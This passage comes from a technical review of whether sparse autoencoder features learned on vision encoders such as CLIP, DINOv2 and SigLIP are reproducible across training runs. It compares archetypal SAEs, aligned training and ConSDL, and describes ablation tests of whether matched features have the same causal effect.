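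For the other three models, CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2, Papadimitriou and colleagues varied the training data instead of repeating the seed test. They used seven mixtures, ranging from five images per caption to five captions per image. Mixtures with more images produced more image features, but the high-energy features stayed in similar places on a two-dimensional map of the dictionary. Such a map distorts distances, so this result is weaker evidence than a matching score.

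### Why runs end in different places

The basic cause is that the SAE's training objective is not convex. A convex loss has no separate valleys, and the average of two best solutions is also a best solution. This does not hold for an SAE, even in the small example of striped fur. One dictionary may list fur (1, 0, 0) first and stripes (0, 1, 0) second, and another may list them in reverse. Both rebuild every mixture of fur and stripes perfectly, but their average contains (½, ½, 0) twice and can rebuild only patches where fur and stripes are equally strong. Matching removes this difference in order, but a loss with separate valleys can also have solutions that differ in content, and training usually ends at a solution near its starting point.

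The equation for a training step shows how the starting point keeps its influence. Fel and colleagues note that, up to a constant, each step moves the dictionary D by

ZᵀA − ZᵀZD.

The first term pulls each feature towards the tokens on which it is active. The second subtracts the features' current directions, weighted by how often and how strongly they are active together. If the fur and stripes features are often active on the same patches, the fur feature's next direction depends on the stripes feature's current one, which depends on the seed. Fel and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation but do not prove that the second term dominates. The first term also depends on the seed, because the encoder that produces Z starts from random weights.

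Having more features than dimensions gives a dictionary more freedom to vary, because one token can then have several exact codes. The earlier dictionary of fur (1, 0, 0), stripes (0, 1, 0), sky (0, 0, 1) and grass (−0.6, 0, 0.8) had four features in three dimensions. The token (0, 0, 0.8) for a patch of sky equals 0.8 × sky, but also 0.6 × fur + 1 × grass. A dictionary without a sky feature could therefore still rebuild the patch exactly with K = 2. The error would be zero, so training on this patch would not move any feature towards sky. Mathematicians have shown that one can recover the true codes if they are sparse enough and the features are distinct enough. Nobody knows whether the tokens of CLIP or DINOv2 meet those conditions.

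Choi and colleagues used artificial data, where the true dictionary is known, to test the effects of dictionary size and rare features. They drew random directions in 768 dimensions and made a million examples, each the sum of about 60 of these directions. With 3,072 true features, all equally common, TopK SAEs recovered the true directions with an average cosine of 0.98, and two seeds agreed at 0.97. With 6,144 features, the scores fell to 0.81 and 0.67. With 12,288, they were 0.18 and 0.15, roughly chance level. The sparse coding method that Choi and colleagues propose as a remedy recovered the same 12,288 features at 0.98, so the data contained enough information and the failure came from the way the SAEs learn.

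They then made some features much rarer than others, so that the hundredth most common feature appeared about a hundredth as often as the first. With 3,072 features, recovery by TopK fell from 0.98 to 0.75, and agreement between seeds fell from 0.97 to 0.69. With 12,288 features, agreement instead rose from 0.15 to 0.36, probably because the SAEs could at least learn the most common features, whereas with equal frequencies they had learned almost none.

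Across these artificial datasets, the methods and settings with higher agreement between seeds also recovered the truth better, with a correlation of 0.90 for the directions. This supports using stability as a sign that features are real, but there are exceptions. With 3,072 features of very unequal frequency, two MP-SAE runs agreed with each other at 0.56 but with the true dictionary at only 0.20.

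Dead features are a simpler source of disagreement. A feature that is never active doesn't affect the reconstruction, so the reconstruction error cannot move it from its random initial direction. On DINOv2 with 12,288 features and K = 32, about 1,300 TopK features were dead on average. Even if they all scored zero, excluding them would raise the average score only from 0.50 to about 0.56. On CLIP, the same settings produced no dead features, and the score was 0.48. Dead features are thus a minor factor in these experiments, whatever their role in the dispute over language models.

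Feature splitting is harder to assess. Different runs may split a dog feature by breed, pose or body part, but ordinary SAEs on CLIP often kept the broad feature. A golden retriever feature in the small TopK dictionary had a counterpart in the large one with a cosine similarity of 0.98, and the similarity was 0.99 for the L1 dictionaries. Across CLIP, DINOv2 and two language models, between 12% and 37% of the reproducible features in small L1 dictionaries had two or more reproducible counterparts in the large ones. The share was much lower for TopK. This count leaves out narrow features that appear in only one run, which are the kind inconsistent splitting would produce. The results still suggest that many broad features remain when a dictionary grows.

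### Shared subspaces

Gerasimov and colleagues found a shared subspace in GPT-2 by comparing the unstable features of their 96 SAEs, those that reappeared in almost no other run. They calculated the r directions that capture the most variation among one SAE's unstable features. They then measured how much of the variation among another SAE's unstable features these directions captured, and compared this with the most that any r directions could capture from the second SAE's features.

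On average over all pairs of SAEs, the borrowed directions did nearly as well as the best ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues attribute instability mainly to different mixtures within the shared subspace. The result is informative because r can be much smaller than the token width. If r equalled the token width, any two dictionaries would pass the test.

If unstable features in vision encoders behave in the same way, a low matching score between CLIP and DINOv2 could have a similar explanation. Both models might represent variation in fur texture, for instance, while their dictionaries divide it along different axes, and one-to-one matching would count the features as missing. The GPT-2 evidence does not establish this for images, and models with a shared subspace could still differ considerably. Choi and colleagues grouped the features of Matryoshka SAEs on CLIP by direction and compared group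 sizes across seeds. With 12,288 features and about 128 active, the rank correlation was only 0.22, so even the number of features in each region of the space depended heavily on the seed.

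## Attempts to make dictionaries reproducible

If runs differ because training leaves the feature directions too much freedom, one remedy is to restrict those directions. Fel and colleagues did this with the archetypal SAE, in which every feature is a weighted average of real tokens. They report a stability of 0.927 on DINOv2, compared with 0.542 for an ordinary TopK SAE. Brzozowski and Chung later traced much of this gain to starting all the archetypal runs from the same dictionary, rather than to the restriction.

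### Features built from real tokens

The name comes from archetypal analysis, a statistical method that Cutler and Breiman introduced in 1994. Instead of learning the dictionary D freely, Fel and colleagues set

D = WA,

where the rows of A are the tokens and W is a learned matrix of weights. The numbers in each row of W are nonnegative and sum to 1; mathematicians call the set of all such rows a simplex. Each feature therefore lies in the convex hull of the data, the region that contains every possible weighted average of tokens. Convex-NMF has the same constraint, but an archetypal SAE also has an encoder network that computes the codes. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAEs*, a blog post about the method, explain that the constraint stops a direction from floating off into parts of the space that contain no data.

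The formula is impractical for a full dataset because, with 250 million tokens and 2,000 features, W would have 500 billion entries. Fel and colleagues therefore ran k-means, an algorithm that groups similar points into clusters, and replaced the tokens with the averages of 32,000 clusters. These averages, or centroids, form a fixed matrix C. The dictionary becomes D = WC, and W shrinks to 64 million entries. At each step, the program sets negative entries in W to zero and rescales every row to sum to 1.

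Suppose there are three centroids, (3, 4, 0) for striped fur, (5, 0, 0) for plain fur and (0, 0, 4) for sky. The weights (½, ½, 0) give the feature (4, 2, 0), which is fur with faint stripes. No weights give a pure stripes feature, (0, 1, 0), because the only centroid with stripes also has fur. An ordinary SAE could learn the pure stripes direction.

The relaxed archetypal SAE loosens the constraint by adding a small learned correction to each feature:

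D = WC + Λ,

where each row of Λ has a length of at most δ. With δ = 1, the correction (−1, 0, 0) turns the striped-fur centroid into (2, 4, 0) and raises its cosine with pure stripes from 0.8 to 0.89.

Fel and colleagues report their main result for this relaxed form, added to a TopK SAE. It explained almost as much variance as ordinary TopK, with an R² of 0.893 compared with 0.895. Its features were also much closer to the data, with an average cosine of 0.94 between a feature and its nearest token, compared with 0.45 for TopK.

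The relaxed archetypal SAE also did better than TopK on two other benchmarks. In the first, Fel and colleagues looked for the feature closest to each direction that a supervised ViT uses to recognise a class. With 32,000 features, the average cosine was 0.50 for the relaxed archetypal SAE with δ = 1 and 0.29 for TopK. In the second, they made collages of four objects and tested how well a single feature could detect each object. The average accuracy on DINOv2 was 94%, compared with 81% for TopK. Neither benchmark measures agreement between runs, so the dispute over stability does not directly affect these results.

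### Stability without convergence

The published code sets W to the identity matrix and Λ to zero before training, so each feature starts as the centroid with the same index. Every run uses the same centroids and therefore starts with the same dictionary. Only the encoder's initial weights and the order of the training data differ between runs. The ordinary SAEs in the comparison did not start from a shared dictionary.

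Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, the agreement between two finished runs, from stabilization, the movement of runs towards each other from different starting points. Runs that share a starting point can be stable without any stabilization. For example, two SAEs that begin with the same dictionary and never update it would get the maximum stability score of 1, whatever the dictionary contains. Stabilization is stronger evidence about the encoder because it shows that training on the data moves different dictionaries towards the same features.

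Fel and colleagues do offer a theoretical argument for stability, but it does not show that runs converge. They prove that if two sets of tokens A and A′ differ by at most ε, the distance between two archetypal dictionaries of k features is at most

√k ε + 2√k min(‖A‖, ‖A′‖).

For two runs on the same tokens, ε is zero, but the second term remains. Any two dictionaries inside the convex hull satisfy this bound, however different their features are.

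To separate the effect of the constraint from that of the starting point, Brzozowski and Chung used the demonstration notebook that Fel and colleagues had published, which trains on DINOv2 patches from pictures of rabbits. They also repeated the experiment on one layer of the language model Pythia 160M. The distances below are 1 minus the stability score:

| SAE and starting point | DINOv2 distance | DINOv2 R² | Pythia distance | Pythia R² |
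|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared centroids | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary, shared centroids | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

On DINOv2, starting an ordinary SAE from shared centroids was enough to raise its stability from 0.567 to 0.932. Adding the archetypal constraint to this setup lowered stability to 0.757 and slightly worsened the reconstruction. Brzozowski and Chung also trained an archetypal SAE with the constraint switched off and got exactly the same numbers as for the ordinary SAE with shared centroids. This checks the code more than it adds evidence, since the two programs perform the same calculation.

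Brzozowski and Chung tested stabilization on Pythia by comparing two runs throughout training on 50 million tokens. This time they measured the average cosine distance from each feature to its nearest neighbour in the other run. Ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts began far apart and ended at a distance of about 0.17. Archetypal SAEs with a shared start stayed at zero throughout. When the archetypal SAEs' initial weights and corrections were randomised, the distance fell only from about 0.88 to about 0.35. These runs did converge, but at roughly half the rate of the ordinary ones.

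The slower convergence may be partly due to a poor starting point. A random average of many centroids lies close to the overall average, so the features may have needed longer to become distinct. Brzozowski and Chung acknowledge that longer training could change how the methods rank.

Their evidence is also limited to one class of images and one layer of one language model, and they took the settings from the published code without trying others. The SAEs in the rabbit experiment explained less than 60% of the variance, compared with about 90% in the ImageNet experiments of Fel and colleagues, so the exact distances may differ there. The published method nevertheless uses a common starting point, and the original comparison did not control for it.

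Fel and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply as of early December 2026. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of DINO that predates the criticism, gives a different reason for interest in archetypes, proposing that tokens are themselves mixtures of them. Concepts would then correspond to convex regions of the space instead of single directions. Archetypes would be a natural way to describe tokens if this were true, but separate runs could still find different ones. The paper concludes that the activations of a single layer would not be enough to identify the concepts uniquely.

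### Cosines and the average token

Brzozowski and Chung raise a second objection, about how stability is measured. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two vectors, measured from the origin. If all the tokens lie far from the origin in roughly the same direction, any two of them have a high cosine similarity, even if they represent different things.

For example, the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8. Their average is (3, 0). Subtracting this average, which researchers call centring, leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions and have a cosine of −1.

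Centring reduced the average cosine similarity between two centroids from 0.298 to −0.001 on DINOv2 and from 0.362 to 0.002 on Pythia. Archetypal features are averages of centroids, so without centring they would look similar even if they shared only the offset.

It is unclear how much this affected the published scores. Fel and colleagues write that they standardised the tokens by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which would have removed the offset. Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or the accompanying software library, but the notebook is a small demonstration and may not match the code for the ImageNet experiments.

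Even without centring, the offset would probably explain only a small part of the high score. If unrelated features had a cosine of 0.3, Mahner and colleagues' chance correction would reduce a stability of 0.927 to about 0.90. The true chance level would be somewhat higher, because Hungarian matching selects well-matched partners from 2,000 features. The published dictionary does contain features that resemble one another. A single direction accounts for about 17% of the features' total squared length, compared with less than 1% for TopK, and the two most similar features have a cosine of 0.973.

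The objection about the shared start does not depend on this issue. Brzozowski and Chung centred the tokens in both their experiments, and the shared start still produced most of the agreement.

### Linking the encoder to the decoder

Ordinary training does not require a feature's encoder weights w to be related to its decoder direction d. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, propose to link them by requiring

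w · d = 1

for every feature.

The choice of 1 is easiest to explain with a token that contains only one feature. If the token is 5d, the encoder gives a score of 5(w · d), and the decoder multiplies d by that score. The result equals the original token only if w · d = 1. In standard SAEs for three language models, Brzozowski and Chung found that w · d was near 1 for many features and near 0 for a substantial share. Features with higher values were more likely to have a close match in a larger dictionary, with a correlation of 0.65. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also reports two distinct groups of features, using the cosine between each feature's encoder and decoder weights.

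Aligned training enforces the condition by learning an unrestricted vector v for each feature and calculating the encoder weights from it:

w = v + [(1 − v · d) / ‖d‖²] d.

The formula adds just enough of the decoder direction d to v to make w · d equal 1. For example, if the "tiger coat" direction is d = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and v = (1, 0, 0), then v · d = 0.6, so the formula adds 0.4d and gives w = (1.24, 0.32, 0). This makes w · d = 0.744 + 0.256 = 1.

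An older method, weight tying, makes w and d identical. Aligned training is less strict because it lets w have any component perpendicular to d. The encoder can use this component to ignore tokens that resemble a feature but do not contain it, which helps when features overlap. In tests by Brzozowski and Chung, weight tying worsened reconstruction and aligned training improved it.

To test stability, Brzozowski and Chung trained SAEs with about 65,000 features on one layer of Google's language model Gemma 2 2B. Aligned TopK SAEs with different seeds were more similar to each other than ordinary ones were throughout training, and the difference appeared early. They show this result only as a curve and give no final score. They attribute the improvement to the link between encoder and decoder, which removes some of the ways two runs can differ.

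Part of the gain may also come from having fewer dead features. About 20% of the features were dead in ordinary SAEs with an L1 penalty and 4,096 features, but almost none were dead after aligned training. If this explains much of the gain, aligned training would help less on CLIP, where large TopK dictionaries with K = 32 already had no dead features. Brzozowski and Chung tested only language models, so the effect of aligned training on vision encoders is unknown.

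### Computing each code separately

Choi and colleagues remove the encoder. An encoder computes each code in a single pass, which is fast but can select a poor combination of features when their directions overlap.

Suppose a dictionary contains fur (1, 0, 0), stripes (0, 1, 0) and tiger coat (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the encoder scores each feature by its dot product with the token (3, 4, 0). The scores are 3, 4 and 5. With K = 2, the SAE selects tiger coat and stripes and reconstructs the token as (3, 8, 0), which counts the stripes twice. An encoder can learn to avoid some of these mistakes, but it has to use the same linear map for every token.

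The method of Choi and colleagues, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning or ConSDL, instead searches for the best code for each token. It minimises

½‖a − zD − b‖² + λ‖z‖₁

over all nonnegative codes z, where a is the token and b is a learned offset. The search algorithm, FISTA, improves the code in many small steps. In the example with λ = 0.5 and b = 0, it would select only tiger coat, with a coefficient of 4.5. The correct coefficient is 5, but the penalty makes every coefficient slightly too small. ConSDL therefore performs a second calculation that keeps the selected features and adjusts their coefficients without the penalty. Here that gives 5 and a perfect reconstruction.

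Training updates the dictionary only after finding the codes, which it holds fixed during the update. Finding a code for a given dictionary is a convex problem, and the seed no longer affects training through an encoder's random weights. Learning the dictionary D and the codes z together is still not convex, so the initial dictionary can affect the result.

Tests on artificial data suggest that better codes have to be used during training. When Choi and colleagues recalculated the codes of a trained TopK dictionary with 3,072 features by search, the correlation with the true coefficients rose from 0.86 to 0.95. With 12,288 features, TopK had not recovered the true directions, although ConSDL had, and recalculating TopK's codes left the correlation at 0.02.

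ConSDL also discourages duplicates. For each active feature, it finds the most similar feature active on the same token. If their cosine similarity s exceeds a chosen limit μ, it adds a penalty of (s − μ)². Features that are never active together are not penalized, so the dictionary can still contain similar features for different situations.

Choi and colleagues compared ConSDL with six kinds of SAE on CLIP, DINOv2, GPT-2 and Pythia. Averaged over all models and settings, ConSDL runs with different seeds had a decoder cosine of 0.84 and a coefficient correlation of 0.78. The six SAEs averaged about 0.71 and 0.57. ConSDL's advantage over the best SAE on each measure was smaller, at 1.9% for decoder cosine and 13.3% for coefficient correlation, but no single SAE did well on both.

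The improvement was larger for big dictionaries on CLIP. With 12,288 features and about 128 active, ConSDL had a decoder cosine of 0.78 between seeds, compared with 0.56 for TopK. About 9,000 of its features had an average cosine above 0.7 with their partners in the other runs, more than twice the number for an SAE with an L1 penalty. The sizes of groups of similar features had a rank correlation of 0.95 between runs, compared with 0.22 for Matryoshka SAEs. Most ConSDL features also had close matches in runs with other seeds on DINOv2.

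Many of the additional features on CLIP were more specific versions of broad ones. A golden retriever feature in a small ConSDL dictionary had six counterparts in a large one, for details such as fur, tails and muzzle shape. Ordinary SAEs mostly kept the single broad feature.

Higher stability did not always make the features more useful for classification. Choi and colleagues tested how well the best one or five features could identify image classes, using average precision, where 1 is perfect. ConSDL scored higher than TopK with one feature on CLIP (0.52 versus 0.46) but lower with five features on DINOv2 (0.50 versus 0.53).

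The search makes training more expensive, and Choi and colleagues tested only fairly small models. They also left archetypal SAEs out of the comparison.

Their experiments with parts of the method removed show why a stability score needs other measures beside it. These are the results on CLIP with 12,288 features and roughly 110 to 130 active:

| Version | Decoder cosine | Coefficient correlation | Near-duplicate features |
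|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 0.84 | 0.72 | 9,270 |
| Search and coefficient adjustment | 0.85 | 0.70 | 5,564 |
| Search and duplicate penalty | 0.70 | 0.49 | 56 |
| Full method | 0.78 | 0.66 | 1 |

The version with the highest decoder cosine had more than 5,000 near-duplicate features. When Choi and colleagues removed them, its score fell, while the full method's score stayed high. Choosing a method by raw stability alone would therefore have meant choosing a dictionary in which nearly half the features were redundant or almost so.

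### What a fair test has to vary

A test of reproducibility should give each run a different initial dictionary, different initial encoder weights if there is an encoder, and a different order of training data. If the method computes anything from the data before training, the test should repeat that step for each run. For an archetypal SAE, this means running k-means again with a new seed, preferably on a different sample of images. Otherwise the runs may agree because they share the result of that step.

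Isolating the effect of the archetypal constraint requires testing ordinary and archetypal SAEs, each with shared and with different starts. Brzozowski and Chung report three of these four combinations on DINOv2. They tested the fourth, archetypal SAEs with different starts, only on Pythia. Their results show that a shared start is sufficient for high stability on DINOv2, but not whether the constraint would help independent runs on a vision encoder converge.

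Measuring the distance between runs during training shows whether they converged or started close and stayed close. The tokens should be centred before directions are compared. The results should also include the agreement between coefficients, the number of dead and duplicate features, and R², because a method can improve one of these while worsening another.

Another approach is to select features for stability. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs trained on GPT-2, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the features that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and contained more stable features. This is a practical way to obtain a reproducible dictionary, but its high stability is partly a result of the selection, a problem similar to that of giving SAEs a shared starting point.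 Some features also drifted towards less reproducible directions during the further training, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

Comparisons between encoders could have the same flaw as the archetypal experiments. Suppose researchers grouped image patches with DINOv2, averaged each group's DINOv2 tokens and CLIP tokens separately, and used the two sets of averages as initial dictionaries. Feature 212 would represent the same patches in both dictionaries before training began. If the features still matched after training, part of the agreement could come from the shared grouping, even if CLIP and DINOv2 would have produced different features from independent initializations.

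## Whether matched features have the same effect in the encoder

Researchers use SAE features to edit an encoder as well as to describe it. To learn what a dog feature does, they can subtract it from the tokens of one layer, run the remaining layers and see how the output changes. If the feature belongs to the encoder and not just to one SAE training run, subtracting the matching feature found by an SAE trained with another seed should change the output in the same way. A high decoder cosine doesn't guarantee this, because it compares what two features add to a token but not which tokens they add it to.

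### Same direction, different patches

An SAE stores these two properties separately, in the decoder direction and the encoder weights. Suppose two SAEs each have a fur feature with the decoder direction (1, 0, 0). In SAE A, the feature's encoder weights are also (1, 0, 0). In SAE B, they are (1, −1, 0), so stripes lower the score. A plain-fur token, (5, 0, 0), gives both features a coefficient of 5. A striped-fur token, (3, 4, 0), gives them scores of 3 and −1, so only A's feature is active after ReLU. B may still reconstruct striped fur well if it has a "tiger coat" feature. The two fur features have a decoder cosine of 1, but removing one has the same effect as removing the other only on plain fur.

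Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found extreme cases in a small artificial model with known features. In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of 22 directions that matched a true feature with a cosine of at least 0.9 were never active when that feature was present, compared with 2 of 22 in a well-trained SAE. Some of these matches pointed the opposite way from the true feature because Bal ignored the sign of the cosine. The usual Hungarian method could not count them as good matches. Others failed because TopK selected competing features instead.

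Conversely, Suvorikova and colleagues show that two features with perpendicular directions can have the same effect if the later layers turn both directions into the same vector. A test that starts from pairs with similar directions would miss such features.

### Removing a feature and its match

Li measured the effects directly in DINOv2 and SigLIP. The procedure calculates a feature's coefficient on every token of an image, subtracts that coefficient times the decoder direction, and runs the later layers. Everything else in the tokens stays in place, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. The resulting change in the output tokens is δ. Li then goes back to the original tokens, removes the feature's match from another seed's SAE, and obtains a change δ′. The output error is

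Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²,

with the sums running over every output token of every test image. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, so the difference between the two changes can be at most half the size of the original change. If removing the match did nothing, the error would be 1. If it changed the output in the right direction but by half as much, the error would be exactly 0.25 and the pair would just pass.

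Li developed the test on layer 11 of 12 in DINOv2, with SAEs of 6,144 features. The main experiments used three other settings, each with one change: layer 6 instead of layer 11, SigLIP instead of DINOv2, or 3,072 features instead of 6,144. Li fixed the limit of 0.25 before measuring these three.

In each setting, Li trained five SAEs with an L1 penalty, using a different seed for each one's initial directions and token order. Li sampled 128 features from each SAE and used Hungarian matching on decoder cosine similarity to find their partners in the other four, which gives 5 × 128 × 4 = 2,560 pairs. The SAEs trained on 4,000 COCO images, and Li scored the test on 500 others.

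| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11, half the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features in each SAE | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Active features per token | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| R² | 0.895 | 0.904 | 0.955 |
| Pairs that pass, of 2,560 | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Strong matches, of 2,560 | 512 | 1,338 | 2,016 |
| Features that pass in all four other SAEs, of 640 | 50 | 211 | 368 |

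In the development setting, 1,038 pairs (41%) passed. Replacing DINOv2 with SigLIP left the share almost unchanged, while halving the dictionary raised it to 70% and moving to layer 6 lowered it to 12%. This fits the earlier finding that dictionary size affects stability more than the choice of encoder does. The three settings keep the same order with a stricter limit of 0.1 (8%, 34% and 61%) and a looser one of 0.5 (16%, 46% and 75%).

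A strong match is a pair of features whose decoder cosine and encoder cosine (the cosine between their encoder weights) both exceed 0.7, which is close to the standard Paulo and Belrose used to count shared features. Every pair that passed in the three settings was a strong match, but many strong matches failed: 208 of 512 at layer 6, 281 of 1,338 on SigLIP and 226 of 2,016 with the smaller dictionary. Counting strong matches at layer 6 would therefore overstate the number of interchangeable features by about two thirds.

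The passes are concentrated in certain features. At layer 6, 50 of the 640 features pass in all four other SAEs, and they account for 200 of the 304 passes. If each pair had an independent 12% chance of passing, fewer than one such feature would be expected. On SigLIP, 211 features pass in all four, compared with about 19 expected under independence. As in GPT-2, the same features tend to reappear across runs.

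At layer 6 and on SigLIP, these features also explained more variance than random sets of the same size in nine of the ten SAEs. The advantage was much less consistent with the smaller dictionary, where most random sets explained more variance than these features in two of the five SAEs.

### Controls and alternative explanations

Li used several controls to check how often pairs pass when no real counterpart exists. In one, Li replaced the second SAE with one whose decoder directions stayed random while its encoder learned. None of the 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. In another, Li trained the second SAE on random Gaussian tokens with the same covariance as the real ones. No pair passed on SigLIP, and one of 2,560 passed with the smaller DINOv2 dictionary; Li did not run this control at layer 6. The matches therefore depend on properties of the tokens beyond their covariance.

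After seeing the results, Li added a control that kept the trained SAEs but paired each feature with another feature's match. None of the 1,536 shuffled pairs passed in any setting, while 54, 230 and 356 of 512 correctly matched pairs passed in the three settings. This is a weak control because a dog feature and a randomly chosen feature will rarely have similar effects. But it does rule out the possibility that removing almost any feature changes the output in much the same way.

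Li also tested copies of the SAEs for which the right answer was known. All 640 pairs passed when the features were reordered and their weights rescaled without changing what the features add. Moving the encoder weights from one feature to another, while leaving every decoder direction in place, made all 640 pairs fail, even though their decoder cosine was exactly 1.

Feature splitting could explain some failures. To test this, Li replaced the match with a sum of up to eight features and, separately, with a weighted sum of all the features in the other SAE. The eight-feature sum added at most five passes per setting. The weighted sum raised the totals only slightly, from 304, 1,057 and 1,790 to 345, 1,104 and 1,852. At layer 6, it turned failures into passes for only 2 of the 2,048 pairs that were not strong matches.

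Simple splitting is therefore a minor cause of failure here. This result does not rule out that the two SAEs share a subspace but divide it along different axes, because a sum with one fixed weight per feature cannot always undo such a difference.

Li had also planned to test whether features that pass keep their meaning, by naming each feature after the COCO object category that covered at least half of its activity. Over 90% of the features got no name in any setting, so the planned comparison was impossible. The few named pairs still show that two features can have the same name without being interchangeable. On SigLIP, all 24 named pairs that passed had the same name in both SAEs, but so did all 12 that failed. With the smaller DINOv2 dictionary, the names also matched in 17 of the 18 failing pairs.

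### Predicting the result without the later layers

Running the later layers takes about a second per pair at layer 6, so testing every feature of two SAEs with 6,144 features would take nearly two hours. Li compared two faster ways to predict the result. The cosine rule uses only the SAEs' weights and predicts a pass if the decoder cosine is at least 0.96 and the encoder cosine is at least 0.71. Li fitted these thresholds on the development setting and fixed them before the main experiments. The layer rule applies the error formula given earlier to what two features add to the tokens of one layer. Li devised this rule after seeing the results.

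The formula follows from a comparison on one token. The original feature adds hd and its match adds h′d′, where h and h′ are the coefficients. Both directions have length 1, so the squared difference is

‖h′d′ − hd‖² = h² + h′² − 2hh′c,

where c is the decoder cosine. Summing over all tokens and dividing by the squared size of the original contribution, Σh², gives

1 + Σh′²/Σh² − 2c Σhh′/Σh².

The first fraction is the squared ratio of the features' strengths, r², and the second is r times their activation cosine ρ, so the layer error is

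1 + r² − 2rcρ.

The layer rule predicts a pass if this error is at most 0.25. If the features are equally strong (r = 1), then c = 0.98 and ρ = 0.95 give an error of 2 − 2 × 0.931 = 0.138, a predicted pass, while c = 0.9 and ρ = 0.8 give 2 − 2 × 0.72 = 0.56, a predicted failure. For given cosines, the error is smallest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − (cρ)². To meet the limit, cρ must therefore be at least about 0.866, so a pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 would exceed the limit even if the features' activity agreed perfectly.

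These are the numbers of wrong predictions among 2,560 pairs:

| Test data and rule | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11, half the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, cosine rule | 57 | 66 | 86 |
| Original images, layer rule (post hoc) | 34 | 23 | 34 |
| New images, cosine rule | 65 | 56 | 81 |
| New images, layer rule (post hoc) | 42 | 27 | 28 |
| New images, activation cosine only (post hoc) | 41 | 57 | 45 |
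| New images and features, cosine rule | 58 | 63 | 63 |
| New images and features, layer rule (post hoc) | 33 | 32 | 38 |

For the new images, Li refitted the layer rule's limit on the development pairs, which changed it only from 0.25 to 0.246. The rule's advantage held on both new images and new features, so it is unlikely to be an accident of the data that led to the rule. However, all the tests used the same SAEs.

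Both rules are accurate, even compared with predicting failure for every pair, which would produce only 304 errors at layer 6. Most of the cosine rule's errors come from being too strict. On the original images at layer 6, 53 of its 57 errors were pairs that it predicted would fail but that passed.

In one planned comparison, Li checked whether the full test's results on two halves of the images agreed with each other more often than the cosine rule agreed with the full test, by a set margin. The difference cleared that margin by a single pair at layer 6, but fell short in the other two settings and in all three on new images. The full test therefore adds little to an overall count of shared features, although it can still correct the result for a particular pair.

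The activation cosine alone did about as well as the cosine rule on SigLIP and better on DINOv2. This is encouraging for matching features between encoders, which can rely on their activity on shared images but not on their directions. However, Li had already matched the features by direction, so the result does not show how well activity would identify a feature's correct match among thousands of candidates.

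The later layers can also change how similar two features' effects are. At layer 6, most of the layer rule's errors on new images were pairs that passed despite a high layer error, so the later layers had reduced the difference. It is more serious for someone editing an encoder when the later layers increase the difference. In the smaller DINOv2 dictionary, one pair had a layer error of 0.178 but an output error of 0.451 on a third set of images. The mismatch was present before the encoder's final normalisation step, so the one remaining layer had increased it.

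Many applications use only one vector per image, such as DINOv2's class token or SigLIP's pooled embedding. When Li repeated the test on that vector, again post hoc, 13% to 69% of pairs passed, almost the same range as before. The layer rule made more errors there, 44 to 93 per setting, but still fewer than the cosine rule, which made 73 to 126.

### Limits of the experiment

The small training set may have lowered the pass rates. The 4,000 images supply about a million DINOv2 tokens, which each SAE saw about 80 times, whereas Fel and colleagues had over 250 million different tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared language-model SAEs trained on smaller samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features with a close match in the large run rose from 2% with 5 million tokens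 to 29% with 50 million, even though reconstruction with the smaller samples was already nearly as good as in the large run. The high R² of Li's SAEs is therefore no evidence that their features would stay the same with more data, and more pairs might pass after training on more images.

The low share at layer 6 is also hard to interpret. The SAEs at that layer use 552 features per token, while Choi and colleagues used 32 to 128. In their experiments, the smallest TopK dictionaries became less stable as the number of active features grew. Middle layers may have fewer reproducible features, or SAEs with so many active features may be less reproducible at any depth. Telling these explanations apart would require SAEs of equal sparsity at both layers.

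The test compares two SAEs on the same layer of one encoder. It cannot compare CLIP and DINOv2 directly because their outputs have different axes. Researchers could apply it to joint dictionaries, which are trained on several encoders at once, by comparing two training runs within each encoder separately.

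## Matching features between separately analysed models

CLIP and DINOv2 have different axes, so their features have to be compared by how they respond to the same images. The usual method is to analyse each model separately and then pair the units that respond alike. Researchers have applied it to single neurons, then to groups of related activity and more recently to SAE features. Its main strength is that nothing in training rewards agreement, whereas training one dictionary on several encoders at once may encourage shared features. A match between separately trained dictionaries must therefore come from something the encoders have in common, a quirk of the test images or chance.

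### Single neurons

An early study, *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015), trained four convolutional image classifiers based on AlexNet on ImageNet. The networks differed only in their random initial weights and were almost equally accurate. The study correlated each neuron's activations with those of every neuron in the same layer of another network, over all validation images and, in the convolutional layers, all positions in each image.

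In the first layer, 17% of neurons had no match with a correlation above 0.5. The share was 37%, 63%, 92% and 75% in layers two to five. Most neurons in the deeper layers had no close counterpart, even though the networks had the same architecture, data and objective. Replacing correlation with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, gave similar results.

Li and colleagues then predicted each neuron from a weighted sum of neurons in the other network, with a penalty that kept most weights at zero. Good predictions used an average of 4.7 neurons in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. They concluded that the networks had learned the same small subspaces but represented them with different axes, much as Gerasimov and colleagues later found for unstable SAE features in GPT-2. The evidence for shared subspaces comes from the early layers, because predictions in the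 third to fifth layers were poor even without the penalty. Li and colleagues did not understand why.

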